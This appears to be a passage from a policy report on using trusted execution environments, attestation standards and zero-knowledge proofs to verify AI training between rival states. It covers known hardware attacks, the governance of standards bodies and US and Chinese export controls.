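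Firmware is harder to review because manufacturers often keep the source code secret. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, approved security firms inspect the code privately and publish a short, signed report. The report includes a hash of the reviewed firmware, which a Verifier can compare with the hash in a server's Evidence. This would suit a verification regime well if both sides accepted the firms. An inspecting party might insist on choosing at least one of the reviewers, since the manufacturer otherwise picks and pays them.

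### Where proof systems go wrong

Most known mistakes in zero-knowledge proofs are in the statement rather than the cryptography. *What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 141 vulnerabilities in software that uses zk-SNARKs. Most were in the circuits, and the usual cause was a missing constraint. The earlier proof about x³ + x + 5 = 35 would have this flaw without its copy constraints.

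A circuit for a neural network would have many more places for such errors to occur. Test vectors for the proof system wouldn't reveal them, because the system would prove exactly what the circuit specified. Governments that adopted an audited library would therefore still have to audit every circuit they wrote for it.

A 2025 result gives another reason to choose circuits carefully. *How to Prove False Statements*, by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, studies a well-known proof system for layered circuits, made non-interactive with the Fiat–Shamir transformation. It shows that for any hash function, one can construct a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false statement. It also shows how to rewrite an ordinary circuit so that it computes the same function but lets a cheating prover "prove" any output they like.

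The attack depends on a circuit that can compute the hash function, so it doesn't affect the simple proofs about keys in the Crypto Forum's drafts. For larger proofs, it means the parties have to agree on the exact circuit, not just on what it should compute. An inspecting party therefore shouldn't accept a developer's "equivalent but faster" version without a new review.

Formal verification could remove some of the doubt about the proof verifier. Programmers write a mathematical argument that the code accepts only what the theory allows, and a computer checks it. ArkLib, an open-source library for the proof assistant Lean, is meant to provide such arguments for components including sumcheck. Rival states could share these arguments more easily than an audit report, because each state can run the checker on its own machines. Each state's engineers would still have to read the theorem, because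 a valid argument could prove the wrong property.

### No certificate for the hardware

All attestation depends on the chip that signs the Evidence. ANSSI reported in October 2025 that no Common Criteria evaluation had covered AMD's SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA or Intel's SGX and TDX. These evaluations often follow a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for one type of product. No profile covered the remote execution that these TEEs offer. ANSSI had certified other TEEs, but none of them could prove to a remote user which code it was running.

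Testing is further along for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds keys and measurements. ENISA's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2026) records a European certificate for the Trusted Computing Group's profile, with ANSSI as the certification body. The certificate shows that the profile's requirements are sound, but not that any particular chip meets them. Laboratories can use the profile as an agreed list to test against. Cloud providers often replace the physical TPM with a software version, and ANSSI found that the code for this version was not available for review.

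Without certification, users rely on manufacturers' documentation and on independent researchers. Those researchers have regularly bypassed the protections for ten years, and ANSSI concludes that the technology "can not be fully trusted". ANSSI still recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence because they make many attacks harder, but it advises customers not to rely on them if the cloud provider may be hostile. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has said that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty.

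### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs. Wiretap and Battering RAM worked only on processors with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which followed in October, also worked on DDR5, which current products use. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists the technologies at risk as NVIDIA's Confidential Compute, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX and TDX. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the affected Intel products are the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6.

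The guarantee that data in memory stays secret failed, and attestation can fail with it. ANSSI notes that a hardware attacker may be able to extract keys from a TEE, which would void all of attestation's guarantees. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that says TEE.fail is cheap and simple and can be completed within three minutes. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a data centre operator has.

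Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that it still considers such attacks out of scope. ANSSI finds that vendors across the industry exclude them too, and also exclude attackers in the manufacturer's supply chain, including states. These exclusions are defensible in a product for companies that rent servers from a reputable cloud provider. But they are hard to reconcile with the consortium's stated aim of making it uneconomic for a machine's owner to snoop, and they leave out the most likely adversary in an inspection.

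Severity scores can hide how serious a flaw is for an inspecting party. Sardar and colleagues compare the TLS flaw, which scores 7.5, with several attacks on the hardware and its firmware that score between 2.5 and 5.9. Two physical attacks, Wiretap and TEE.fail, have no entry in the main vulnerability database. Sardar and colleagues infer that attestation over TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But a missing entry may only reflect the manufacturers' view that they aren't responsible for such attacks. For an inspecting party, TEE.fail is probably more serious than the TLS flaw, because engineers can replace a bad protocol with a software update.

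Commercial customers compensate by choosing a cloud provider they trust to guard the building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) points out that attestation doesn't show who is hosting the machine, so a customer may receive valid Evidence from a genuine chip in an attacker's workshop. An inspecting party knows who the operator is but has no reason to trust the operator's guards, so it would need some physical control of its own.

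### Preparing for quantum computers

Quantum computers threaten the elliptic-curve signatures behind much of today's attestation, as well as the proofs in the Crypto Forum's drafts. They threaten hash functions far less, so M's digest would remain useful. Some standards have begun to adopt replacements. SPDM 1.4 includes ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 2.0* (2026) lists both among the algorithms in an American profile that took effect in April.

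The consortium is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Rachel Wan of Google proposed a special interest group to guide the industry's preparations, starting with a charter and one to three near-term deliverables. Intel has said that post-quantum cryptography will be a priority for TDX. But a server is ready only when all of its parts are. If the GPU and main processor authenticate each other with ML-DSA but the processor signs its Evidence with an elliptic-curve key, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge the Evidence.

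Verification agreements have an extra reason to adopt quantum-resistant signatures early. A bank usually no longer needs an attestation once the transaction is over, but the signed log of M's training might be needed to settle a dispute 15 years later. By then, an operator with a quantum computer could forge a replacement log and backdate it. Each side can guard against this with little effort by storing a hash of every log when it receives it. A forged log would not match the stored hash, even if its signature passed verification.

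Secrecy is harder to protect after the fact. Someone who records encrypted inspection traffic today could decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists, if the connection used only elliptic curves to agree on its key. Connections that carry model weights or cluster details should therefore switch to quantum-resistant key agreement before it becomes urgent to replace signatures.

### Which results could a regime reuse?

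Results are easiest for rivals to accept when each side can reproduce them. Both could quickly rerun the ProVerif models, the SPDM interoperability tests and the test vectors for the Crypto Forum's proofs with their own staff and computers. They would still want to extend the formal models, for instance to include an operator who owns the building, but they wouldn't have to start again.

An audit report is harder to reuse because its value depends on the auditors' skill and independence, and on the version they reviewed. The inspecting party should treat published audits as lists of known mistakes and have its own reviewers examine the exact release that the operator will run. If each review took 30 working days, as the dstack audit did, a project with monthly releases, such as Coconut SVSM, would need 360 working days of review a year, or nearly two full-time reviewers for a single component.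 Reviewing only the changes would reduce this work, and so would freezing a version for a year and accepting only security fixes.

A verification regime would find almost no hardware testing it could adopt, and repeating the existing work would not fill the gap. Its evaluators would need to test attacks by the machine's owner, which manufacturers treat as out of scope, and they would need design documents that manufacturers don't normally publish. A government could perhaps obtain these documents from a company on its own territory, but it would have far more trouble persuading that company to show them to a rival country's engineers.

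## Who makes the decisions in the three bodies, and who pays?

Large technology companies control the Confidential Computing Consortium through voting seats that come with the highest membership fee. The IETF has no members, and its working groups look for agreement among individual engineers, many of whom work for companies that sell products that depend on the result. ZKProof's committees choose their own members. Public agencies can take part in all three bodies for little or no money, but none gives a government a vote.

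### The consortium's votes and fees

The consortium is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit, and not a separate organization. Its charter, last amended in May 2025, is part of the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* and creates three classes of member:

| Class | Annual fee | Governing Board | Technical Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier | $60,000, with an initial commitment of two years | One vote each | One vote each |
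| General | $5,000 to $30,000, depending on headcount (free for a start-up's first year) | One elected representative for every ten General members, up to four | Can observe |
| Associate (approved non-profits, open-source projects and government bodies) | None | No vote | Can observe |

Members must also join the Linux Foundation, which is free for government bodies. Associates can't stand for election to the board, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium.

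The Governing Board approves the budget and sets policy. An ordinary decision at a meeting needs a simple majority, with at least half of the voting representatives present. A change to the charter needs approval from two-thirds of the whole board and from the Linux Foundation. The foundation also has final authority over how the consortium uses its money. Board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise, but the technical council publishes its minutes and recordings.

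In June 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Leadership* page listed ten people on the board. Eight represented Premier members: AMD, Google, Huawei, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TikTok. The other two came from Hushmesh, a cybersecurity start-up, and Rivos, which works on RISC-V processors. A Google employee chaired the board. NVIDIA employees served as the board's vice-chair and as chairs of the technical council and the outreach committee.

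By October, Alpha Compute had joined as a Premier member and gained a vote on both the board and the council. If nobody else has joined or left, six of the board's eleven representatives now make a quorum, and four of those six can make an ordinary decision.

Nine Premier members of the Confidential Computing Consortium would pay $540,000 a year between them, and General members' fees add to this. The consortium's spending is modest. For its 2026 research grants, it received 35 proposals from 32 organizations and funded two, for $91,000 in total. Under its *project progression policy*, each project can get up to $7,500 a year for test hardware and software. That is far less than the price of a server with current AI chips, so developers who want to test attestation on one probably need to borrow it from a chip maker or cloud company.

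The same policy governs how projects join. A new project needs a sponsor on the technical council and then a majority vote of the council. The Linux Foundation's staff draft the project's legal documents, and the board takes the final vote. Only Premier members have seats on the council, so a project that none of them will sponsor can't join.

Accepted projects usually start in "incubation", a stage with no minimum standard for production readiness. To graduate, a project must show that at least two independent organizations use it successfully in production, and win two-thirds of the council's votes. Admission by the consortium is therefore not evidence that software is ready for an inspection. Each project makes its technical decisions under its own charter, so the board can refuse to fund Veraison but has no direct say in how Veraison's code evaluates Evidence.

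### Rough consensus in the IETF

IETF working groups don't make decisions by voting, so nobody can buy a vote. People take part as individuals, and anyone can join a mailing list or submit a draft without paying. Meeting fees, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society cover most of the IETF's costs. Participants' employers usually pay for their time and travel, which favours companies that can keep an engineer on one subject for years.

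The groups decide by "rough consensus", which doesn't require everyone to agree. *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) quotes the rule that the dominant view should prevail, with dominance "not to be determined on the basis of volume or persistence". Twenty engineers from one company who repeat the same objection should therefore count for no more than one engineer who explains it well. A group's chairs judge whether it has reached consensus, which gives them considerable influence.

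A finished draft then goes to an Area Director, who oversees several groups, and to the whole IETF for a last call. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which consists mainly of the Area Directors, makes the final decision. A single Area Director can hold up a document by raising an objection that its authors have to resolve.

The IETF is rewriting these rules. The main draft was in its working group's last call in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. IETF slides on the rewrite confirm that informational documents also need rough consensus and the steering group's review. Tsyrulnikov's receipt for AI inference would therefore need both if he took it through the IETF, even though he isn't asking for it to become a standard.

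A participant who thinks a group has ignored an objection can appeal first to its chairs, then to the Area Director, the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. Salz and Bradner (2024) treat disputes within a group separately from failures of the process itself. A small agency can use these appeals to contest a decision that favours a large company, though it would have to argue that the decision was unfair or technically wrong, and could not rely on harm to its country's interests.

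### ZKProof's five committees

ZKProof has had its current structure since May 2023. The Standards Committee oversees working groups and approves specifications. The Editors maintain the Community Reference, the Events team organizes workshops, and the Executive handles money and administration. The Steering Committee assesses the whole effort and is supposed to publish an annual report.

Each committee can revise its own core membership and elects its chair by majority. One or two members of the Steering Committee observe each of the other committees, and the Executive must include people from all of them. The wider community of more than 1,000 people elects nobody, and the published rules set no terms of office or appeals procedure.

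This arrangement has worked tolerably for a small academic community. ZKProof listed Dan Boneh of Stanford and Ran Canetti of Boston University and Tel Aviv University among its early steering members, and few people in the field would question their expertise. But a government that lost an argument over a specification would have nowhere to appeal. Under its charter, ZKProof promises only to represent conflicting views properly when it can't reach consensus.

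The ZKProof website lists 37 partners but not what each contributes. They include Google, Microsoft, Deloitte, the bank ING and the security firm Trail of Bits. Many of the others are blockchain companies or foundations, such as Aztec, the Ethereum Foundation and the Zcash Foundation. None of the 37 is a government agency. The list seems to include past supporters, since it still has Novi, Facebook's digital-wallet business, which closed in 2022.

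Blockchain money has probably influenced what researchers work on. A blockchain needs short proofs that thousands of computers can check with little computation, whereas an inspecting party could accept a large proof that took an hour to check if it required less computation to produce.

### Who can start, block or copy the work?

| Question | Consortium | IETF | ZKProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start work? | Anyone with a suitable project and a sponsor on the technical council | Anyone can submit a draft, but a group has to adopt it | Any team whose short proposal the Standards Committee approves |
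| Who can block it? | A majority of the council or the board | A group without rough consensus, or the steering group | The Standards Committee |
| Who can fork the result? | Anyone, under the project's open-source licence | Anyone can implement it, but not publish an altered version of the text as they please | Anyone who credits the source |
| What happens to patents? | They depend on each project's licence | Participants must disclose those they know of | Contributors must disclose theirs, and licence terms should be reasonable |
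| Who must act on a flaw? | The project's maintainers, under their own policy | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |

If the consortium took Veraison in a direction that an inspecting party disliked, the party could copy the code the same day and develop the copy independently, which is called forking. It might not be able to use the Veraison name, because the charter requires projects to transfer their trademarks to the Linux Foundation or its subsidiary. It would also have to fix its own bugs.

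The IETF's copyright rules let anyone copy and translate a whole RFC, but they generally don't allow publishing a modified version outside the IETF. Two governments that wanted a stricter version of the Entity Attestation Token could write a separate document that cites the RFC and lists their extra requirements. ZKProof's Creative Commons licence would let them edit ZKProof's documents directly.

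One piece of ZKProof work is already moving to the Linux Foundation. LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *generic zk snarks* describes a project that starts from Lai's draft on polynomial commitments, with Lai as its initial committer. The project aims to cover how to combine the components securely, which is not the task of any ZKProof group. Its specifications will use the Community Specification License and its code the Apache 2.0 licence. Contributors grant patent licences under both, which gives users firmer protection than ZKProof's policy does.

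Patents are harder to escape than copyright, since a fork of the code infringes the same patent as the original. The IETF's policy is meant to give working groups as much information about patents as possible, as early as possible (Bradner and Contreras, 2017, *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology*). Participants must disclose any patents held by them or their employers that they know apply to their own contributions. The IETF doesn't judge whether a patent is valid and doesn't require a free licence.

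The timing of a disclosure matters, as btw.media's *the patent disclosure that arrives after consensus* explains. If a group learns of a patent before it adopts a draft, it can compare alternatives. After last call or deployment, the same news can force a redesign or waste work companies have already done. The damage could be worse for a verification agreement, because both sides might have to renegotiate a format they had already built into their inspections. The policy also doesn't bind a patent holder who never takes part.

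ZKProof's *Charter, IP Policy, and Code of Conduct* requires disclosure from patent holders who contribute to the Community Reference or submit proposals, and strongly encourages it from everyone else. ZKProof wants patent holders to license their technology on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, preferably ones that allow free open-source versions. Such terms can still include a fee, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if a holder refuses.

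### Who has to fix a flaw?

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a Verifier that lets an operator pass off another model as M. If the bug is in one of the Confidential Computing Consortium's projects, that project's maintainers are responsible. Under the consortium's *Security Response Policy Guidelines*, every accepted project should document how people can report vulnerabilities and how it will announce them. The guidelines set no deadline for a fix. A bug in a project with emeritus status, such as Keystone, may never be fixed.

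Each project also decides who hears about a flaw before the public does. Software makers often give large users early notice so that those users can protect themselves, and cloud companies are obvious candidates. An operator under inspection might therefore learn of a flaw weeks before the inspecting party and use it to cheat in the meantime. An agreement would need a rule that both sides are told at the same time.

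If an IETF specification has a flaw, someone has to volunteer to write a replacement, because an RFC never changes after publication. ZKProof has a procedure for new versions but doesn't assign anyone to start it. Manufacturers are responsible for flaws in their chips and firmware, and none of the three bodies can order them to act.

European law has begun to add some outside pressure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act has lighter rules for an open-source "steward", an organization that supports free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent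 that it is involved in developing the software.

The Confidential Computing Consortium says the Linux Foundation can act as steward for the consortium's projects. The consortium's test is whether a project is intended for commercial use or is part of software on sale in the EU. In August, a few weeks before the rules took effect, the consortium's executive director, Mike Bursell, was still asking members which projects they used in commercial products, so the consortium apparently didn't have a full list.

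The steward's role helps a verification regime only a little. The steward doesn't have to write the fix. A flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the 24-hour warning, although an inspecting party would want to hear about it immediately. The warnings go to European authorities, so inspectors elsewhere would need their own arrangement.

### Do vendors set the terms?

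All eight Premier members on the June board make chips, sell cloud computing or run their own huge data centres. Several also train large AI models. Most of the votes therefore belong to companies that an inspecting party would check or whose hardware it would depend on.

Vendors are prominent in the IETF's attestation work too. The RATS architecture names five authors, one each from the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, Microsoft, Sandelman Software Works, Intel and Huawei. The Intel author, Ned Smith, is one of the working group's three chairs, according to the IETF. None of the five worked for an organization whose business was inspecting others. Their employment doesn't prove bias, and specialists in chip attestation mostly work for companies that build it.

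Writing as a Google engineer who works on confidential computing, deeglaze complains in *Move fast, make shit* that companies build incompatible attestation services to "differentiate" themselves. The three services deeglaze compared all returned a signed token, but the tokens meant different things. Intel's service confirmed that a report came from genuine, up-to-date hardware but did not check the software measurements. Microsoft's passed on the measurements for the customer to compare. Google's checked the start-up software of its own product, Confidential Space.

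deeglaze gives a commercial explanation. Executives see that standards make platforms interchangeable, and interchangeable products are harder to sell at a premium. If that is right, the main danger for a verification regime is not that a vendor will slip a bad clause into a specification, where others can read it. Vendors can simply leave the most useful things unstandardized. deeglaze notes, for instance, that the consortium has no mandate to standardize hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines.

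deeglaze estimates that a system that lets cloud customers supply their own firmware would cost at least $20 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain. The build cost is about 220 times the consortium's research grants for 2026. Microsoft had offered a private preview of the idea, but too few customers wanted to maintain their own firmware. A cloud company that declines to spend this money may be responding to high cost and weak demand rather than protecting its position.

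Arm is deeglaze's example of a company that has done better. Arm also has a commercial motive, but its motive favours openness because it sells chip designs for others to build and needs clear public documentation. It has a reference Verifier in Veraison, and its engineers have taken the input and output formats through the IETF.

Competitors can cooperate when a shared problem delays them all. Linux developers delayed some security fixes for confidential computing for months because they had not agreed on a threat model. Engineers from Intel and AMD then wrote one together, and the Linux developers adopted it.

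Defenders of these bodies can point to three safeguards. Open licences let a dissatisfied government take the code and change it. The RATS mailing list has a public archive, so anyone can find out who proposed a clause and who objected. Competing implementations, such as the two SPDM programs whose developers tested them against each other, can expose a specification that only one company knows how to follow.

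These safeguards work well against a company that wants an advantage over its competitors, because the competitors have the skill and the motive to object, but less well where the companies' interests coincide. For example, chip makers generally exclude physical attacks by a machine's owner from their threat models, and no rival gains by insisting on including them. A government could fork Veraison to build a second Verifier, but it could not make its own version of an NVIDIA chip, and the new Verifier would still rely on the same manufacturer's keys. Correcting this weakness requires a participant whose interests differ from the companies'.

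### What a public agency can do now

An agency can join the Confidential Computing Consortium for free as an Associate. It can observe the technical council and contribute to the special interest groups, which do much of the drafting. The most relevant of these is the Regulatory and Standards group, a board subcommittee that meets every other Monday. According to the consortium's *Committees* page, the group wants to influence regulation and standards by providing "objective, vendor-neutral analysis". An agency could ask it to analyse the case where the data centre's owner is the adversary.

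Agencies can also ask the consortium for its views. In early 2026 it answered two consultations, one from NIST on the security of AI agents and one from the UK government on secure AI infrastructure. The technical council worked on the NIST response at two meetings in February and agreed to attribute it to the whole consortium, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026). Only Premier members vote on that council, so a government should read such a response mainly as the industry's view.

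The Confidential Computing Consortium's UK response (2026) recommends research on making attestation reports work across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA hardware. An inspecting party that faced several makes of chip would need such reports.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* asks the US government to define levels of "Confidential AI", including one at which the provider is technically unable to see users' data, and to do so while "working closely with the Confidential Computing Consortium". The companies that sell the products would then help decide which ones qualify. They know the technology better than almost anyone, so excluding them would be foolish, but the government should have its own experts write the final text.

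In its NIST response, the consortium acknowledges that TEEs don't protect against all physical attacks and that existing protocols for attestation over TLS vary significantly in quality, with known relay and diversion attacks. It adds that confidential computing blocks monitoring tools that inspect a program's memory. The consortium's blog post about the two responses, *Securing the Agentic Future*, leaves out the TLS attacks, so officials should read the full responses.

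Neither consultation asked how parties that distrust each other could verify AI training. A government that asked the consortium this would probably get a serious answer, since Bursell has already taken an interest in the subject. Governments can also write guidance themselves and invite industry to comment. NIST did this for confidential computing in the cloud in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), with comments open until 13 July.

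A small amount of money would achieve a lot in the consortium. Funding ten more of the 35 research proposals would cost $455,000, at $45,500 each. deeglaze urges companies to pay open-source maintainers under contracts that specify how quickly they must respond. The consortium's guidelines impose no duty to fix flaws, but an agency that relied on Veraison could create one by signing such a contract.

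In the IETF, an agency's employees can start by joining the RATS mailing list. They could submit an Internet-Draft that defines a claim such as "training operations" precisely enough for two governments to calculate the same number. The group's charter covers formats for Evidence, so the draft would be in scope, but the agency would have to persuade enough participants to work on it. A common format for appraisal policies would be harder to standardize, because the charter excludes it and the steering group would have to approve a change to the charter.

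Organizations can also write formally to the IETF. In 2023 the Internet Architecture Board warned that attestation could restrict which devices and software people may use on the open internet. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023) replied in defence of other uses, such as confirming that a program is the one whose privacy properties somebody has analysed. The Internet Architecture Board (2024) answered on 9 February 2024. A treaty body could use the same channel to explain what inspectors need.

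ZKProof may be the easiest of the three to influence, because few people do its work. The ZKProof Standards Committee welcomes unsolicited proposals for working groups, and an agency could propose one on circuits for neural networks, which no existing group covers. The agency would need a team of cryptographers who could spend perhaps two years on the specification. Agencies without such a team can comment on drafts during the two 90-day review periods, or contribute to the Community Reference, as NIST once did.

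## Could rival states rely on standards made in these bodies?

Rival states could probably rely on the published specifications. American and Chinese engineers have worked on some of them together for years, and the two countries' export rules mostly don't restrict openly published work. Relying on the other side's chips, signing keys and code hosting is much harder, and a shared standard does little to make that easier. Governments have fought over standards of this kind, and Germany, an American ally, raised some of the sharpest objections.

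### Chinese companies in the consortium and the IETF

Wei Pan, who worked for Huawei, wrote the IETF's attestation architecture with Birkholz and three others, and Huawei engineers also wrote the 2026 profile for AI agents. The architecture is neutral between types of processor by design, so a Chinese chip can act as the Attester just as an American one can.

Two of the Confidential Computing Consortium's seven founding Premier members, Alibaba and Huawei, were Chinese. In comments that the Linux Foundation published in October 2019, Alibaba said it had offered cloud servers with Intel's SGX since April 2018, and Huawei said it had secure environments in billions of devices. Huawei joined five months after the US government restricted exports to it.

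The Chinese membership has changed since then. In March 2024 the Confidential Computing Consortium (2024) announced TikTok as a Premier member. TikTok was created by China's ByteDance but has its headquarters elsewhere, so counting it as Chinese is debatable. By June 2026 Huawei and TikTok had seats on the board, but Alibaba did not.

Chinese companies are still joining other foundations based in the United States. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) announced in September that Alibaba Cloud and the chip maker Cambricon had become Platinum members of the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a popular AI programming library. This is limited evidence that rival states would rely on verification standards made in such bodies, because governments are usually more cautious about security technology than about programming tools.

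A company's membership in a standards body does not commit its government. A company may join to sell its products abroad while its government prepares for foreign suppliers to cut it off. Still, China has engineers who helped write the attestation architecture and could explain its weak points to Chinese negotiators.

### The 2019 restrictions on Huawei

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. Sending a listed organization goods, software or technology covered by US export rules requires a licence. "Technology" includes technical information, so an American engineer who explained a design to a Huawei engineer at a standards meeting risked breaking the law. The department's account in the Federal Register (2024) describes four attempts over five years to deal with this problem.

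| Date | What the department changed | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | A temporary licence let US companies work on 5G standards alongside Huawei | It didn't cover other standards, and it ended in August 2020 |
| June 2020 | Companies could release certain low-level technology to Huawei in standards organizations | Other listed organizations weren't covered, and companies found the definitions unclear |
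| September 2022 | The permission covered many more listed organizations, and some cryptographic software and technology | More than 400 organizations added since June 2020 were listed under provisions it didn't cover |
| July 2024 | Qualifying standards work no longer falls under the export regulations at all | The standard must be public, or its developers must intend to publish it |

In the meantime, the restrictions led US companies to stop sharing information in international standards bodies because listed organizations took part. Some bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organization told the department that its lawyers would keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend. Another warned that companies shut out of a standards group might not disclose the security flaws they found. In attestation, both sides could then be using a Verifier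 with a flaw that only one of them knew how to exploit.

The department changed course because it concluded that losing American influence over standards threatened national security more than releasing some low-level technology would. This motive makes the exemption more durable than a diplomatic concession would be, since the United States would hurt itself by withdrawing it. But the department issued the 2024 change by itself, as an interim rule, and could presumably issue another.

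The 2024 rule dropped the requirement that exempt standards be ones "with which compliance is not mandatory." This may be its most useful change for a verification agreement, because a treaty would make its data formats mandatory, and work on them might have fallen outside the earlier exemption. The rule now also covers work on a standard after its publication, including conformity tests. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards-related activity exemptions* (2024), the rule applies to all parties on the Entity List. An American engineer and a Huawei engineer could therefore work together in the IETF to define a claim such as "training operations" and then test each other's programs.

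The exemption's limits matter for inspections. It covers software and technology under the lightest controls, plus certain cryptographic material, but not the chips themselves. Detailed designs of an advanced AI chip would probably need a licence. An appraisal policy that two governments never intended to publish might need one too.

The regulations also generally don't apply to software, such as open-source code, that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The consortium's code and the IETF's free documents meet this condition more easily than the standards that ISO sells under copyright. One commenter raised the problem with copyrighted standards, and the department replied that the new exemption for standards work made a separate change unnecessary.

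Financial sanctions differ because they can bar Americans from dealing with a named party at all. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the Linux kernel's list of maintainers, citing "compliance requirements". The Linux Foundation, which hosts the consortium, employs several of the kernel's leading developers. The Russians could still download and change the code, but they lost their formal role in deciding what went into the official version. A state that worried about such treatment would want its own copy of any code the agreement relied on, and people able to maintain it.

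### China's draft controls of October 2026

China proposed its own restrictions on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to its export catalogue, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government functions or critical information systems. It also covers design technology for AI chips built from stacked or closely packed components.

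The controls should leave work on open standards largely unaffected. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, so a Chinese company could publish an attestation format or the code of a Verifier. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls also don't extend to using a model through a programming interface. The status of unpublished work is less certain, since privately exchanging drafts with an American company might count as an export if the drafts revealed a listed technology.

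China's commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Whatever the motive, the American and Chinese rules would have a similar effect on verification. Engineers could share a format publicly but would need permission to share the chip designs that a serious hardware evaluation requires, so an agreement would have to include that permission.

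### China's own security module

China began building an alternative to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) long before the dispute over Huawei. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, China set up a group in 2006 to develop trusted computing based on its own intellectual property. In December 2007 it published a specification for what became the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The TCM does much the same job as the TPM but uses China's own cryptographic algorithms.

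TCMs and TPMs exist side by side. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* is a service page for a server whose built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China. Customers there can add a small card with either a TCM or a TPM. An inspecting party examining the same server model in two countries could therefore find different components signing the measurements.

An early draft of China's security standard for printers, copiers and other office devices required the TCM and made suppliers guarantee that political or diplomatic factors would not disrupt the supply of third-party technology. Foreign manufacturers complained that replacing the TPM would cost too much. SESEC reports that the final version, published on 29 September 2024, made the TCM optional and dropped the clause on supply. Commercial pressure evidently softened this standard, but it would be unwise to expect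 the same flexibility for military or AI computing.

China is still developing this family of standards. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology* (2025) records a July 2025 plan to revise the specification for trusted computing on servers, the machines an AI inspection would cover. In December 2025, a Chinese committee opened a consultation on a cryptographic module standard that has four security levels, as does the American FIPS 140-3.

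Foreign companies have their own reasons to distrust Chinese standards. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* counts close to 300 new Chinese cybersecurity standards over several years and warns that the government can use them to push companies into invasive product reviews. An American AI developer might fear that an inspection under Chinese standards would become another such review.

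Rival states could still use a common format, because a signed token can name the algorithm that produced its signature. A Chinese server could sign with a Chinese algorithm and an American one with a NIST algorithm. Each government's Verifier would then have to support both algorithms, and each government would have to trust the other's algorithm enough to act on the result.

### How the TPM became an international standard

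The TPM is the best precedent for turning an industry's attestation specification into one that states have formally approved. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, took it through a fast-track procedure for "publicly available specifications" (PAS). The procedure has four main stages:

1. The joint committee of ISO and IEC accepts an outside organization as a PAS submitter.
2. The organization submits a finished specification, together with a report explaining how it meets the committee's criteria.
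3. National standards bodies comment and vote. At least 75 per cent of those casting a vote must approve, according to ISO (2009).
4. ISO and IEC publish the text. The submitter can remain responsible for maintaining it and must respond to problems that national bodies raise.

An earlier version, TPM 1.2, became ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009. The group then submitted TPM 2.0, a much larger design, to replace it. In comments dated October 2014, Germany's standards body, DIN, repeatedly asked for the whole proposal to be withdrawn (DIN, 2014).

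Many of DIN's complaints were about control. The new module would be on when a computer arrived, and the owner couldn't switch it off completely. The owner wouldn't control some of the module's sets of keys, and firmware or the operating system could override the owner's control of others. DIN feared that German government computers might end up "under alien control", and doubted that the design was compatible with a right to the integrity of computer systems that Germany's constitutional court had recognized in 2008.

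Other objections were about quality. Many commands were optional, so two modules could both comply and offer different protections. The text discouraged short RSA keys but set no minimum length. DIN also argued that a fast-track vote was the wrong way to replace a standard with something so different, and that the Trusted Computing Group had neglected the 2009 edition and ignored critical comments. DIN wanted the committee to reconsider the group's right to submit specifications.

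The proposal passed anyway. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted in favour, including China, Russia and the United States but not Germany. The announcement does not give the number of votes against, but if the list is complete, there were at most seven, because approval required 75 per cent in favour.

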